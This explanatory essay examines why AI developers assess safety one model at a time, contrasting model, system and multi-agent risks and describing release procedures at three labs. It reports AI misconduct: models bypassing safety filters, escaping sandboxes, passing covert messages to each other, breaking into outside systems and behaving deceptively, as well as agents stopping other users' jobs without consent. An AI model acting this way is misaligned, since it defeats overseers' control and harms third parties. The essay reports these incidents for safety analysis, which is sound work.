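# Why AI developers assess safety one model at a time

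## What is assessed when a model is assessed

Per-model assessment means judging the safety of artificial intelligence one trained model at a time, usually around the model's release. The leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all work this way. They test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and then decide on what terms to release it. Most of the laws that bind these companies also impose duties for individual models, often once the computing used in training passes a set amount. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company's risk assessment "begins with evaluating the capabilities of individual models".

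People almost always use a model as one part of a larger product, such as a chatbot, coding tool or automated assistant, and some of these products now interact with other companies' products. Harm can start in any part of a product or in how two products affect each other. Developers may focus on the model because of where the danger lies or because of who is accountable for it.

### Models, systems and agents

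Training produces a model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and an architecture, the design of the calculation that uses them. A system is a model together with the things that let someone use it, such as a chat window, standing instructions, a web search tool or a filter that blocks some requests. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction, based on a search of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. The search found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and the definitions of "AI model" often described a model only by its place in a system.

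Courts and regulators have already had to distinguish between a model and the product built on it. When the makers of AlienChat, a Chinese chatbot app, stood trial over obscene material, the court blamed them rather than the underlying model, because parts of the app outside the model had drawn the material out. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority objected to the personal data used to train GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but it banned the ChatGPT service. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may still have been in the model's weights, which website disclosures don't change.

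Some of the confusion comes from the OECD, the intergovernmental body whose wording most legal definitions follow. Its 2019 text described a model as a representation of the outside world inside a system. By 2024 the term also covered any function from inputs to outputs, which nearly describes the whole system. The OECD said that its definition of an AI system leaves liability aside. EU lawmakers nonetheless adopted very similar wording in the AI Act, which has to assign different duties to different companies.

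The model in a safety test is usually a small family of versions. Developers save snapshots during training and make variants for particular purposes, such as Anthropic's "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. Several of Anthropic's biology scores for Mythos 5.1 come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, because versions with safeguards tend to refuse the test requests, which hides what the model can do. No customer ever used that snapshot, but per-model assessment still counts it as the same model.

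A developer can also release one set of weights as two products. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is on general sale with strict filters on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser filters and is for vetted customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the current pair, released in November 2026. One product can also contain several models. When a question triggers Fable's safeguards, most Claude applications send it to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, if it concerns cybersecurity, and to Opus 5 if it concerns biology, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers who reach Fable through the programming interface have to set up this fallback themselves, so two firms that pay for the same model may well be running different systems. The rest of the system affects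 safety results too. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on claude.ai, the site's standing safety instructions improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

An agent is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, and the surrounding software carries it out and feeds the outcome back to the model. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts how Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine this way. Claude lost money, in part by repeatedly selling metal cubes below cost. A later attempt, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", went much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then moved to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where it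 lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 because the customers were different.

The developer is the company that trains the model. EU law uses the word "provider" for whoever places a model on the market, which can be a separate legal entity. For example, Anthropic Ireland, Limited is the provider of Anthropic's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. A deployer is the person or company that uses a model or system, and often a third firm builds the system that the deployer uses.

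Developers also use their own models heavily. Internal deployment means using a model inside the company that built it, whether or not the model is released publicly. Before Fable 5.2 went on sale, it helped Anthropic's engineers with software migrations that Anthropic calls "otherwise-infeasible". Internal use carries its own risks. Anthropic reports that it caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters in rare cases and, more rarely, starting other agents with their permission checks off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

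Fable 5.2 went through the usual steps from training to release. Anthropic first trains a model on a huge mix of text and other data, then trains it further to behave as an assistant. It tests snapshots during training, mostly in-house, and also brings in outside testers. Before deciding whether to launch, it compares the results with the limits in its safety framework, the published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does about them. It releases the model with a system card, a document on safety and capabilities that mostly describes the model, not a larger system. Anthropic set out these steps in the card for Fable 5.1. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the newer card, found its account of training essentially unchanged. The post also went through the card's sections on pilot use and on testing by the research group METR and the UK's AI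 Security Institute. OpenAI follows a similar order. Before it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promised to publish the details of its tests in a system card at launch, and its *Safety overview* appeared on the day of release.

### The four units of assessment

A unit of assessment is the thing a safety judgment is about. It can be a model, a system, a company or a group of interacting systems. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use a similar division in *Position*. They call the prevailing approach "model-level governance" and discuss the governance of systems, companies and agents as complements to it.

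Assessing a model means asking what anyone could do with its weights, so testers have to imagine the systems that other people will build with it. For example, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in its safety framework, meaning that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This judgment about the model assumes a surrounding system that provides those tools and that access.

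A system assessment examines what one product does for its users, with its own tools and safeguards. Its findings can go out of date when someone adds a tool or rewrites an instruction, even if the weights stay the same. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that a model's supplier cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only when the model is used in a particular agent, with particular tools, in a particular setting. They still see a use for model-level work. For example, preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable when done in the model itself than in every product built on it.

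A company-level assessment examines the organisation's incentives, internal reporting channels and decision-making. Goemans and colleagues think this is a useful foundation but warn that it can turn into box-ticking, and that it works poorly for models whose weights are free to download, because responsibility for them is dispersed. Anthropic's Risk Report, a periodic assessment of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones, goes part of the way towards assessing the company as a whole. The August 2026 edition covers the company's models and actions as of 15 July. However, much of the report's evidence comes from the same per-model testing that goes into the system cards.

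Reid and colleagues argue that failures in groups of interacting systems "do not decompose across individual agents", so nobody can find them by checking the agents one by one. Who could check the whole group depends on who governs it. If one organisation runs every agent, it can examine them together. If several organisations share a marketplace with common rules, each controls only its own part. On the open internet, there may be no common rules.

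### An example: two agents and $1 million in orders

Suppose a chain of hardware shops uses a purchasing agent that runs on developer A's model, and its wholesaler uses a pricing agent that runs on developer B's. Both companies have given their agents ordinary commercial instructions. The chain has told its agent to keep the shelves full and to order early when prices start to climb, and the wholesaler has told its agent to raise prices when orders exceed the forecast.

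Developers A and B check their models for dangerous abilities and find nothing relevant to buying or selling hardware. The buyer tests its agent on two years of past prices, the seller tests its own on two years of past orders, and both agents do well. But the past prices could not rise in response to the buying agent's orders, and no customer in the seller's records bought more because the price had gone up.

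On a Friday evening the purchasing agent places an order for $40,000, which the buyer wants. The order beats the forecast, so the pricing agent raises the price. The higher price triggers the purchasing agent's instruction to order early, and the next order is a quarter larger, which pushes the price up again. If the orders keep growing at that rate, the ninth brings the total to about $1.03 million. Everything after the first $40,000 is a mistake, and on Monday morning the buyer owes roughly $1 million for stock it cannot sell.

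This is an interaction failure, a harm that arises from several AI systems acting together and that tests of each alone would not show. Both agents followed their instructions. More testing of developer A's model would have found nothing, because there was nothing wrong with it. The buyer might have caught the problem by building a simulated seller that reacts to orders, but that would be a test of two systems together. Goemans and colleagues likewise count miscoordination between agents among the failures that nobody can assess by evaluating a model in isolation.

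The example is somewhat ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted companies for their 2026 study and found that few were deliberately connecting agents to one another. Agents that faced the outside world mostly did narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering customer questions. But consumers' own agents had started using companies' automated services, so two agents can meet without either company planning it.

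### Three explanations and what they predict

The two developers in the example may each assess only their own model because they think risk lies mainly in the model. On this view, dangerous abilities come from training and carry over to every system built on the model, so checking the model protects all of those systems. Goemans and colleagues say this view assumes that a model's abilities depend primarily on the computing and data used to train it. They think the assumption is weakening, though they accept that model-level governance remains relevant.

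If risk is the reason developers assess one model at a time, they should reassess a model when the evidence about its risk changes. If someone discovers a technique that makes a year-old model far better at hacking, its developer should reassess that model immediately, even if no launch is planned. An unreleased model used inside the company should get the same scrutiny as one on sale, since being unreleased doesn't make it less capable. On this view, the purchasing loop is a real but secondary problem that developers can reasonably leave to others.

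The accountability explanation is that someone must be legally responsible for a harm, and a company can test and repair only what it controls. Developer A can run its own model thousands of times, retrain it or withdraw it from sale. It may be able to buy access to developer B's model, but not to the seller's instructions or order book. On this view, a company should therefore assess only what it controls.

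Inside that boundary, however, the accountability explanation predicts more than per-model testing. A company answers for all its own models and can run them together, so its assessments should also cover how they interact. There are many such interactions to assess. Anthropic, for example, advertises Fable 5.2 as able to coordinate "hundreds or even more than a thousand subagents". Similarly, if developer A in the example made and operated both the purchasing agent and the pricing agent, it should test them together. If companies test their models only separately even in that situation, accountability and control cannot fully explain the practice.

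Another possible reason is that assessment follows the product calendar. Executives need a yes or a no before the launch date, and customers and journalists want to read the results afterwards. The model becomes the unit of assessment because it is what the company sells. The Fable 5.2 page presents the price, benchmark scores and safeguards together and points readers to the system card, and OpenAI introduced its findings on GPT-6 Astra as being about "the safety of this launch". If the calendar drives assessment, the work should cluster around launches. New evidence about an old model would tend to wait for the next release, and a model that never goes on sale would get less attention.

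These explanations can all be true at once. A developer may sincerely believe that the risk is in the model, accept legal duties that name the model and its provider, and do most of the work just before launch because that is when the duties take effect and customers start using the model. All three explanations predict much the same behaviour for an ordinary public release, so even a long run of careful launch assessments would not show which of them apply. Models that stay in-house are better evidence because the predictions can differ. The risk explanation predicts a full assessment of such a model, while the calendar explanation predicts a thin or late one. The accountability explanation's prediction depends a good deal on whether the law covers internal use at all.

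## The technical case for treating risk as a property of the model, and its limits

The risk explanation for per-model assessment depends on the technical claim that most of the danger in an AI product comes from the trained model inside it. The claim holds up well for risks that come from what a model knows and how it tends to behave. It is weaker for misuse, where the harm depends on who is asking and why, and it fails for some harms that arise when several agents interact.

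### Reasons to look at the model first

The model limits what the software around it can achieve. Goemans and colleagues, who want governance to reach beyond the model, raise this as an objection to their own position. They accept that many of the best-known cases where added software made a model much more capable involved models at or near the frontier. One was Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and was the first agent of its kind to find a "zero-day", a security flaw unknown to the software's makers. Most products, such as language-learning apps and customer service agents, add nothing significant to what frontier AI can already do. A developer that has tested its model thoroughly therefore knows most of what there is to know about those products' dangerous abilities.

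For years, most of the progress also came from training. A model's prediction error falls along a power law, by roughly the same proportion with each tenfold increase in the computing used to train it. An outsider could therefore guess much about a model's abilities from the size of its training run. Only a few companies can pay for the largest runs, and safety work has concentrated on them. Their small number makes them convenient to regulate, but it doesn't show that the danger is in the model.

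*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two traditions of safety work. Safety engineers usually work on "downstream" safety, assessing a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Work on frontier AI mostly concerns "upstream" safety, which covers questions that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. Training shapes a model's behaviour as well as its abilities, so a model that tends to deceive people could do so both as a coding tool and as a chatbot. This is presumably why Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, make changes to the model their first line of defence against misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend.

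A fix in the model also reaches every product that uses it. If a developer manages to remove knowledge of a dangerous virus from the weights, all the products built on those weights lose it, including ones the developer has never heard of. A filter in one chatbot only protects against misuse of that chatbot. The difference matters most when someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Whoever has the weights has the model's knowledge and behavior, and can leave out the filters, account checks and monitoring. Retraining can undo some fixes in the weights too, but a developer can keep knowledge from a thief only if it is already missing from the weights when they are stolen.

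These arguments don't require safety to be a property of the model in every case. Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) argues that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system or the setting where people use it, and that choosing well takes skill and careful thought. The post was a reply to two computer scientists who had put much more weight on the setting.

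### What a model cannot know about its user

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that a model usually lacks the information it needs to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. Its main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model writing the email never sees. A developer that wanted its model to refuse all phishing emails would have to make it refuse ordinary emails too, including marketing.

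Narayanan and Kapoor see the same problem in biology. Would-be bioterrorists need to obtain materials, grow cells without killing them or infecting themselves, and spread the result, but most of the questions they would ask are about biology in general. Disinformation is even harder to prevent by changing the model, because it need not be false. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading content on social media had 50 times the effect of false content. Even if a model produced only accurate text, a propagandist could ask it for news summaries and add misleading context afterwards.

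They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, where attackers use its outputs. Email scanners and lists of malicious links work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Companies that host models can also look back over hundreds of queries from one account, which is much easier than judging each query as it arrives.

The essay allows exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them, and the same goes for reproducing memorised copyrighted text. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented. They say the argument applies mainly to misuse and less strongly to accidents and bias. This leaves them closer to O'Keefe than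 the two titles suggest, since all three accept some work on the model and some outside it. But Narayanan and Kapoor want a general presumption for misuse, and O'Keefe considers a general presumption unhelpful.

The phishing argument is a strong case against relying on refusals, but a much weaker one against testing what a model can do. If a model is too weak to help anyone make a pathogen, it doesn't matter who is asking. Narayanan and Kapoor want "red teaming", in which testers act as attackers, to give early warning of what real attackers will soon be able to do. Agents have also changed the phishing example somewhat since 2024, because an agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords can see the whole scheme. But a careful criminal can still divide the work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment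 in which attackers combined models, each safe alone, to complete harmful tasks that neither could do reliably by itself.

A developer can supply some of the missing context by checking the user. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) describes a system that sorts a model's outputs into categories and releases the sensitive ones only to users with the right credentials. Anthropic similarly sells the same weights to the public as Fable and to vetted customers as Mythos. Tests of the model establish that the weights contain dangerous abilities, and the developer decides who can use them by assessing the customer, not the model.

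Narayanan and Kapoor also think the belief that safety is a property of the model persists, even where context matters more, because "it would be convenient for everyone if it were true". Companies could decide with confidence whether to release a model, researchers could work on the problem with their existing technical methods, and a company would be liable only if its model's safety guarantees failed. They add that a developer has little reason to find out how well its model would work in the best possible hacking system, since it might discover a danger it can't remove and would then have to admit releasing the model anyway. They argue from incentives and give no evidence of what any company was thinking. OpenAI's public finding that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity counts against the idea that developers always avoid such discoveries.

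### Capability added after training

Even if a developer tests a model as hard as it can, other people may make the model more capable afterward. Goemans and colleagues call improvements that come from outside the base model "non-model gains". They list three ways governance focused on the model can fail: the developer may not manage to draw out an ability during testing, it may find the ability but be unable to block it, or the harm from missing an ability may grow. Their paper concentrates on the first.

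Inference gain comes from using more computing power while the model is running, for example by letting it reason for longer or compare many attempts at an answer. Goemans and colleagues cite Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model that performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini by repeatedly combining its draft answers into better ones. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Extra running time therefore narrows the gap between the best closed models and models that anyone can download, so a criminal might not need to break through a closed model's safeguards. It also weakens the link between training compute and danger on which legal thresholds depend.

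Systems gain comes from tools, better instructions and arrangements of several agents. A developer built Big Sleep, but outsiders have also built systems that find security flaws. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and used it for espionage. Such systems are cheap compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a design once it is public. Better models may also widen the range of systems worth building. Goemans and colleagues note that simple additions help less as models improve, while complex systems with many tools can help more.

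Asset gain comes from assets that the developer's testers don't have, such as classified weapons research, unpublished data on pathogens or specialised military equipment. The paper cites work in which specialised data improved a model's performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. The data in that work wasn't secret, and the paper acknowledges that the effect of secret data is very hard to estimate. Only a limited number of organisations hold such assets.

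A model's risks could also change after testing if it were used to control a robot, because its mistakes could then cause physical accidents. Models that keep learning while in use could drift away from their safety training. Today's models are mostly static because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones.

Diffusion effects, the last item on the list, differ from the others because they come from many AI systems operating at once, not from any one system becoming more capable. If most companies use the same few models (a monoculture), a subtle flaw in one model appears at every company that uses it. If agents trade with one another in a financial market, one agent's mistake can set off a chain of others. According to Goemans and colleagues, the abilities of such a group of systems "cannot be predicted at the model level".

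Much of this list makes per-model testing harder but doesn't undermine the case for it. Developers can run a model for longer and build good tools for it before release, and they already try to. Goemans and colleagues suggest testing what an attacker with a given budget and amount of time could achieve, because the absolute limit of a model's abilities is increasingly hard to find. They also suggest that developers watch public leaderboards and code-sharing sites for new techniques, then retest models already on sale. If the risk explanation is right, we would expect developers to do this anyway, but researchers at a leading developer still have to recommend it, which suggests that it isn't yet routine.

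The paper's examples vary in how much they prove. The Qwen and DeepSeek results come from general benchmarks, so they don't show a small model catching up at making weapons or breaking into networks. The espionage case involved real misuse, but of a leading developer's product, which fits the objection that the model still matters most. The paper argues in response that as cheaper models improve, more people can do dangerous things even if the best models stay ahead. It concludes that model-level governance should be "complemented rather than replaced", with some responsibility passing to companies whose systems add significantly to a model's abilities. Most of its authors work for a developer that would benefit from sharing that responsibility, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

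### Two experiments with teams of agents

Two studies from October and November 2026 tested groups of agents directly. Srinivasan and colleagues asked whether a team behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. They used five Claude models, from Opus 4.1 to Mythos Preview, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers scored the finished program on 100 others, 28 of which described patients with sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so no program could meet both goals, and the agents had to choose between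 them. Catching 27 of the 28 cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, while a program that averaged $1,000 per patient could treat only 14 people.

In the comparison runs, one agent wrote the whole program. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents that could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

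A second task reversed the pattern. The agents built a program that recommended 50 news articles from a set of 90, in which the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. In a third set of tests, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, the oldest model, Opus 4.1, had the clearest gap. So a company could not have used tests of a single agent, or even of a team on a different task, to predict how its team would behave.

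Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts. Teams running on Mythos Preview were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data, discovered fewer of its failures, and were less likely to attempt a fix when they did discover one. Across all five models, differences in testing, discovering and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers assigned the team structures but only observed these behaviours, so even the 84% figure doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

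Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole program and to make one of the coding agents the safety lead, with authority to change any file. This changed how the team was organised without changing the model.

The size of these gaps is weak evidence about ordinary work. The researchers chose the two programming tasks because earlier work had already found a gap there, and they deliberately set conflicting goals. They tested only Claude models. They also treated the single agent's choice as the right one. That is easy to accept for sepsis, but less obvious where a manager might reasonably prefer a different balance.

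*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies agents that work for different people. In its 77 scenarios, simulated users share something scarce, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group food order or a queue for merging code. It compares a coordinator, a single agent that serves all the users, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. It tests five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, though not all five in every setting.

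The teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. When between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, a coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another and 7% for a team that could not. Larger teams also had more inactive agents. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents instead interfered with other users, stopping or shrinking their jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did so. This interference usually went with a better group score, so a test that measured only that score would have favoured it.

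In the group orders, one user made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The message nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but it often arrived too late to use. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, and 73% of the Opus 5 teams then kept the request, against 46% when rerun without the rule. In the clinic, clearer instructions to every agent raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The model was evidently capable enough, and the failures came from how the agents divided and timed their work.

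Comparing the teams with a coordinator sets a high bar, since people with competing interests can't always share one agent. The study also didn't compare the teams with groups of people, so it can't show whether agents do worse than the humans they might replace. The amount of computation it required does suggest a practical reason for testing models one at a time. Running an Opus 5 team through 74 of the scenarios once uses about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process.

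Neither study measures how often such failures happen outside a simulation. Some serious incidents have happened. Paliskara and colleagues point to a group of OpenAI agents that hijacked a German wiki and to an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Business Scores Rose as AI Teams' Ethics Lagged* (2026) reports estimates by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised board and roughly 700 took part in the later Hugging Face attack. The number of agents doesn't by itself make an incident an interaction failure, because a single agent might have done the same thing in a test. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy" and their behaviour at scale as very uncertain. Consistent with this, few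 of the companies that Reid and colleagues heard from were deliberately connecting agents to one another.

### Which risks a single-model test can bound

A test bounds a risk if its result sets an upper limit on the harm, whatever other people later do with the model. Tests of one model vary a good deal in how far they can do this.

| Risk | Can tests of one model bound it? | What the answer depends on |
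|---|---|---|
| Dangerous knowledge | Mostly | Testers need to try as hard as a real attacker would |
| A tendency to deceive or resist control | Partly | The model has to behave in tests as it does in use |
| Longer running time or better tools | For a while | Someone may find a much better method after the test |
| Restricted data or equipment | Rarely | The owner has to take part in the test |
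| Innocent-looking requests with a harmful purpose | Only if the model lacks the ability | Otherwise someone has to check the user or the use |
| Failures among several agents | No | Someone has to test the group |

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) build the last of these limits into their definition of "emergent systemic risk", a property of a group that reduces safety, arises from how its members interact and can't be observed by testing a single model. They describe their framework as conceptual and haven't yet validated it by experiment, and the definition alone can't show that such risks exist.

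*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents chose between two services. The group completed all eight available jobs if it sent at least six requests to service A and at least two to service B. Suppose that each agent, tested alone, chooses A 70% of the time. If the nine agents choose independently, they complete about 7.4 jobs on average. If they all react to the same signal in the same way, they complete six jobs when they all choose A and two when they all choose B. The average then falls to 4.8, although a test of one agent would show 70% in both cases.

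The 70% and the perfect agreement are simplifications, but the experiment found the same kind of effect. The researchers gave the agents random numbers to help them choose, either one number for the whole group or a different number for each agent. With two of the models, the agents chose each service at nearly the same rate either way, but the group results differed markedly.

Copies of one model are especially likely to react alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares the routes that agents and people chose after receiving the same message about other drivers. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had an average journey of less than an hour, and none of the agents did. Each agent's choice could look sensible, since it is reasonable to avoid a road that others are expected to take. The paper therefore recommends testing whole populations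 of agents.

A developer can do some of this alone. Developer A in the hardware example could run fifty purchasing agents on its own model and see what they do when the same price rises. Anthropic has already backed such research. Its fellowship programme supported both studies of agent teams, and Anthropic researchers co-wrote each.

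## How a release decision is made inside a developer

A new model's release has to wait for a safety assessment, because someone must approve it and will first want to know whether the model is dangerous. Developer A could also run its fifty purchasing agents together, but nothing at the company would have to wait for those results. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each written down how they decide whether to release a model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their procedures, and some of the changes cover more than a single model.

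### Who tests, who approves and who can refuse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires that a model reaching the "High" capability level in a dangerous field not be released until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

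A developer can still release a model that reaches a threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical for cybersecurity. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was Critical, its first finding at that level, and it launched the model that month.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also starts from levels of ability. Before any outside launch of a model that has reached one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured argument that it has made the risks manageable. It extends this review to large-scale internal use when the ability could speed up AI research.

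Anthropic has the most detailed rules about who does what. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether plans that depend on it can go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, normally see the report only after that decision. They must approve it if the case for going ahead rests heavily on the argument that other developers' systems would create much of the risk anyway.

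OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with their models. Anthropic also publishes its Risk Reports, with some passages removed. It gives the full text to at least 200 employees, partly so that they can object if the public version leaves out too much.

In all three companies, insiders make the final decision. The companies also adopted per-model assessment before the law required it. Anthropic's first policy dates from September 2023, almost two years before the EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. OpenAI now has a second document for its legal duties. That document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, says that OpenAI's own framework "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". Legal duties may help keep per-model assessment in place, but they can't be the original reason for it.

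### Why a release suits an organisation

A trained model is convenient to approve. Its weights don't change between testing and the release meeting, so everyone at the meeting is discussing the same model. The launch date sets a deadline for testing. A named executive signs the approval, so people will know whom to ask if something goes wrong. The executive can also enforce a refusal, because the company still controls who can use the model. Refusing at that point costs some revenue, whereas withdrawing the model a year later would break the products of every customer who had built on it.

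Agents already in use don't come up for approval in this way. Suppose that over a year 20,000 shops set up purchasing agents on developer A's model. Each shop writes its own instructions, connects its own suppliers and changes both whenever it likes. The last agent is no more dangerous than the first, but at some point there are enough of them that a small price rise sets off thousands of early orders at once. Nobody at developer A was ever asked to approve or reject 20,000 purchasing agents. Developer A could still cut the shops off or limit how often their agents can act, but it has no set date by which it must consider doing so.

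A single long-running agent poses a smaller version of this problem. OpenAI describes a model that got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. The company paused internal use of the model after this and similar incidents. It also built monitoring that follows the whole sequence of actions, because checking each step had not been enough to judge the outcome.

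A company can, however, set its own decision points when there is no launch, such as every six months or each time the number of agents with permission to buy things doubles. Anthropic had a similar rule for models from October 2024. It repeated its full assessment when "effective compute" had grown fourfold or when six months of improvements made after training had accumulated. Effective compute counts both the amount of computing and the efficiency of the algorithms, so tripling both is a ninefold increase. The lack of a natural decision point helps explain why companies didn't start by assessing groups of agents, but it's a weaker reason for never assessing them.

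### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

The most serious failure on OpenAI's 2026 record came from a model it had no plans to release. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past the controls that should have kept them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research systems and into those of Hugging Face. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, summarises OpenAI's account, in which a research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol did most of this. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they left each other messages by writing files to a shared service for software packages. They also reached the internet through that service.

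A release review would not have caught this, because no release was coming. Testing a single agent also couldn't have shown that agents were leaving each other messages. OpenAI already monitored some internal work, especially the training runs it thought riskiest, but not every run where a model could use tools.

OpenAI first paused frontier models in any research cluster job that could run code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could restart. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold. The new monitoring used roughly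 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves, a considerable amount for a company that is usually short of it.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause. She argued that the length of a delay matters less than whether a company gives itself "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

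The next escape came within five weeks, on 20 September. An agent working on a training task that involved searching found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. In August OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. If this was such an alert, they took about five times as long as allowed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that a kill switch had failed. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

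OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, during that pause. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* attributed the delay to concerns raised by the company's researchers, while Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) described the release as cancelled. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), safety chief Saachi Jain said that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

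Per-model assessment worked here as its defenders would hope. The company tested one model, found a problem in its behaviour and did not release it.

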